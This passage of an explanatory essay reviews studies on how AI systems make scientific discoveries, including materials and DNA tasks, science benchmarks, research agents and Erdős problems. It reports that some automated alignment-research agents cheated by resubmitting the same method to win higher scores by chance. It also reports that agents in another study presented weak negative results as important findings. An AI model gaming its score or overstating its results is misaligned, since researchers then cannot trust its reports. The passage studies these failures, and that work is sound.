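For example, if μ = 0.4, α = 0.1, β = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, discoveries should make up between 2% and 10% of the output. The plausible new guesses would include three to nine false ones for every true one. A model therefore can't make more discoveries of this kind without making more mistakes, unless it gets better at identifying which candidates are likely to be true.

The researchers tested the theory by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, on data from two fields. In materials science, the models had to name a compound from its chemical elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure. The test compounds were added to a public database later than the training examples. In genetics, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three kinds of cell.

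More monofacts led to more discoveries in both fields and with both models. For instance, with 16 attempts to name each new compound, gpt-oss-20b succeeded 21.3% of the time after training without monofacts, and 27.8% of the time when all its training examples were monofacts. The variety of the training data doesn't explain this, because the trend remained when the researchers kept the number of different combinations of elements constant. More reasoning at test time improved the results but didn't remove the trend. Repeating the training data three or five times did remove it, probably because the model began to memorise the examples.

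Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether this ability carries over from one field to the other, and found that DNA data could supplement materials data but not replace it. When they trained gpt-oss-20b on 4,000 examples from each field, it generally got better at finding materials as the share of monofacts in the *DNA* examples rose. At the highest share, it slightly outperformed a model trained on materials alone. A model trained only on DNA did much worse on materials, and the share of monofacts made no difference.

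This counts against the strong claim that general heuristics are enough without knowledge of the field, but the test was harsh. A model just trained to answer every question with a DNA edit may write bad chemical formulas for reasons that have little to do with discovery. The mixed training also used twice as many examples as the materials training, which might explain its small advantage.

"Discovery" here also means only naming a compound that someone else had already recorded, and the model got no feedback between attempts. The model relied heavily on the description of the compound. The best-trained model's success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when it had only the list of elements. An inventor looking for a new material doesn't usually have a description of its crystal structure.

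### Exam questions and research problems

A model can pass exams in a field without knowing what a researcher in that field needs to know. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) had experts divide real research projects into 43 recurring tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, and then prepare 1,125 questions about these tasks.

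GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used test of advanced science questions. On the research questions, the best score by any model was 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. The research questions may be harder, so the size of the gap isn't very informative.

Within chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on working out how to make a molecule, but only 23% on identifying a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which records how the molecule's atoms respond to a magnetic field. DENDRAL did a similar job with mass spectra in the 1960s, using rules that chemists had supplied. If GPT-5 relied mainly on a general method, one might expect its chemistry scores to be more even.

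The best models from four companies also tended to fail at the same tasks. On 4 of 22 questions about making a class of porous materials, all four gave the same wrong answer. Song and colleagues suspect that the models learned from similar data and would therefore share gaps in knowledge. Misleading questions could also lead the models to the same wrong answer, although a panel of experts had checked all the questions.

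### Does reasoning learned in one field help in another?

AI companies have improved their models' reasoning largely by training them on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If this training taught the models a general method, they should also get better at science.

Song and colleagues found that present AI systems do rely on general method, up to a point. They compared two DeepSeek models that share the same base, only one of which reasons at length before it answers. The reasoning model did better in all four sciences. One task was to judge whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a checklist for predicting whether a drug will work when swallowed. The reasoning model scored 100% and the other scored 65%. Both had presumably learned the rule, but applying it takes several steps, and a general habit of working step by step helps.

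Further reasoning helped less. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high added seven percentage points in chemistry and no more than two in any other field. This fits Perkins and Salomon's comparison of general strategies to hands, which need something to grip. More reasoning can help a model check a molecule against a rule it knows, but it won't supply a fact about porous materials that the model never learned.

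Song and colleagues also tested models on eight research projects. In each, the model proposed candidates, a program scored them, and the model tried again. One project was to find the most polarisable of 1.37 million metal complexes (molecules with a metal atom at the centre), meaning the one whose electrons an electric field shifts most easily. Three models found it within 100 proposals. The chance of finding it with 100 random picks is about 1 in 13,700.

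These models had done poorly on questions about metal complexes. Song and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't strictly need detailed knowledge of how structure determines properties, and that a sense of which direction to search in may matter more. This is some of the best recent evidence for the power of a general method. But the questions were about properties other than polarisability, such as the charge on the metal atom. A model could get those wrong and still know that large molecules with loosely held electrons tend to be more polarisable, which would be a very useful hint.

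In another project, the models had the opposite problem. They answered questions about individual chemical reactions well but had trouble combining reactions into a complete recipe for a molecule. They often wrote molecules that can't exist, and they did no better than older programs designed for the task. This shows that knowing the steps isn't sufficient and supports the premise that success depends on combining them well.

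No model was best at all eight projects, and rankings still vary by field in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks in September but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 points to 167 in software engineering. That gap is small, but the change in ranking between fields would be surprising if performance depended only on one general ability.

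### Two unpublished research questions

In all of these experiments, someone had already decided what counted as success. Researchers usually have to decide this themselves, and they also have to judge which ideas are worth more work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can do the same.

In one test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, it had six days to write its own paper. It had $3,000 to spend on the language model, plus computing time for experiments. It couldn't look up the answers because the original papers weren't public. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions.

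The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were quite good and closely resembled the directions the authors had taken, but the agents tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, then presented the negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

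The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the objections that human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results.

A lack of domain-specific intuition was probably part of the problem, because the agents misjudged what makes a result worth publishing. But many of their mistakes had little to do with machine learning. They stopped exploring too early, stayed with approaches that weren't working and ignored explicit limits on the paper's length. An experienced researcher from any field might have avoided these mistakes. Wolf and Mieg similarly found that the best inventors stood out for their control over when to widen and narrow the search. In this respect, the agents seem to have had plenty of knowledge of the field but too little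 general method.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on the question, and no human newcomer tried to answer it in six days, so it's hard to say how badly the agents did by comparison. But the choice of model probably wasn't the main problem, because Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

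### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in another study in the same broad field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to run agents that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. These included deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong.

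For each kind, three to five benchmarks measured how much a training method helped. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap to perfect behaviour on one and 10% on the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, while a method that closes half the gap on both scores 0.5. If a method doesn't help at all on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

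Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, testing them and sharing the results. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top-scoring method also helped on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten kinds of behaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

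The researchers warn against comparing these results directly. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. The people contributed 30 ideas, or about four for each kind of behaviour. If people and agents were equally good at having ideas, and the scores followed a bell curve, the best of four ideas would on average be 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 150 would be 2.6 above it. The agents would therefore usually win.

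The scoring rule also favoured the agents. A person whose idea failed on one benchmark scored zero, while an agent could see the problem and fix it. In three of the seven cases, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared 30 such runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests the agents didn't need an expert to tell them where to begin. They still relied on human knowledge of the field, though, because every run started with the survey of published research.

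The contrast with Kirgis's study is informative because both studies used the same language model on machine learning tasks, so the model's knowledge of the field was about the same. One important difference is that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents got a score after each attempt, while the agents in Kirgis's study had to judge their own progress. The other agents' shared results and the survey may also have helped.

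People supplied the benchmarks, and choosing them well took knowledge of the field. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to new tests. Even with several, some agents cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method, which could score higher by chance. The researchers checked 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating.

Many research problems lack benchmarks like these. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

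### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Mathematics mostly avoids this difficulty, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used such checks to test AI systems on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, looking for ones that were both interesting and difficult.

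Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Erdős problems had already become an informal measure of progress in AI. The benchmark has 68 problems, and five AI systems each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The fixed list and budget make the results easier to interpret, because nobody can report only the successes.

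By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. This total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it can't be compared directly with Astra's two. It does show that some of these previously unsolved problems were within reach of people and machines that autumn.

Astra's low score shows that a reliable test isn't enough if a system rarely proposes anything that passes it. The score doesn't show whether Astra lacked method or knowledge, since expert mathematicians had plenty of both and hadn't solved these problems either. The test also leaves out an important part of research, judging which problems are worth solving, because Bloom had already done that.

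### Who should get the credit?

Even when an AI system answers an apparently open problem, it may have found the answer in someone else's work. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post.

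Finding those papers was useful, but it was not the same as solving the problems. The mistake came to light quickly because the papers existed and a specialist was paying attention. A similar mistake would be much harder to notice if a model had learned an argument from an obscure paper and reproduced it without naming the source. Because nobody can read everything in a system's training data, any claim that the system used a general method to discover something carries the same uncertainty.

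Bloom later called a set of results from Astra "big news", so he wasn't dismissing AI in general. A formal proof makes such results easier to trust, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters.

It can be just as hard to tell how much of an invention came from general method and how much from knowledge of the field. IEEE Spectrum's *Can We Automate Eureka Moments?* describes Iprova, a company near Lausanne that uses software to find links between distant fields. The telecoms company Ericsson wanted a way for two mobile devices to create an encryption key that nobody else could copy. Iprova's software found a link to lithium batteries, where tiny growths called dendrites form at random. The dendrites give each battery its own changing magnetic signature, which a nearby device can measure and use to create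 a key. The idea led to several patents.

Combining ideas from distant fields is a very general heuristic. The software's main contribution was its collection of patents and technical papers, which covers far more fields than any one engineer could know. But Ericsson supplied the problem, and Iprova's staff normally repeat the search, check related patents and consult the client before settling on a proposal. The article doesn't report how many of the software's suggestions they reject, so the software's hit rate is unknown.

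A sales demonstration gives some idea of what the software does with less human help. A journalist wanted a better way to transcribe interviews, and the software suggested combining a new microphone with two programs that recognise speakers. The salesman called this "fairly 'obvious'", but said he hadn't used the tool's full capability.

### Can a system do without taste?

Researchers often use "taste" to mean a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. *Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) defines it for physics as an intuition about which of several explanations that fit the data is most likely to hold in new situations.

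Their example is the Lorentz transformations, which relate measurements of space and time made by observers moving relative to each other. Physicists first introduced these equations to fit experimental results in electromagnetism. Albert Einstein later showed that they follow from simple principles, one of which is that the speed of light is the same for all observers. The two versions make the same predictions about those experiments, so a program that scored theories only by how well they fit would rate them equally, even though Einstein's was far more useful for developing new physics.

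Cruz-Martinez and colleagues think that present AI systems lack taste and are unlikely to learn it from text. The second claim is less certain, because if intuition is a form of recognition, a model might acquire taste from enough examples of good and bad research ideas. But researchers rarely publish their failures, and it can take decades to find out which theories were worth pursuing.

However, Cruz-Martinez and colleagues also argue that a system can explore usefully without taste, as long as its candidates are "diverse and runnable". For example, physicists rarely have time to check every way their model of an experiment could be wrong. A program could run hundreds of alternative models and identify those that change the result, without first having to pick out the promising ones.

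The same argument could apply to invention. AlphaEvolve and Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents both succeeded by testing many candidates, although their language models probably tended to propose candidates worth trying. The diversity of the candidates may matter less than testing them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no correlation between how widely their agents explored different kinds of method and how well they performed. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed about the same or fell slightly.

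Eric Bonabeau, the chief technology officer of a biotechnology company, likes the false statements language models sometimes produce because these statements can suggest unusual connections. This fits Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory that discoveries and errors come from the same source. But Bonabeau also told IEEE Spectrum that machines can't tell whether something is interesting, and he thinks Iprova is right to leave that judgement to people.

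How well a system can do without taste depends on how accurate its tests are. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 designs, only one of which is good, and a test passes every good design but also 5% of the bad ones. About 51 designs will pass, and 50 of them will be bad. If better taste raises the number of good designs to 50 in 1,000, about 98 will pass the same test, and 50 of them will be good.

A more accurate test could pick out the one good design from the 51. Such a test might take an afternoon for a paper clip but years of trials for a drug. In theoretical physics, there may not yet be an experiment that can distinguish between the candidates. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues accept this limit to their argument. A system that can propose a hundred ways for a model to be wrong can also propose a hundred plausible explanations for any strange result, and physicists would still have to decide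 which to take seriously.
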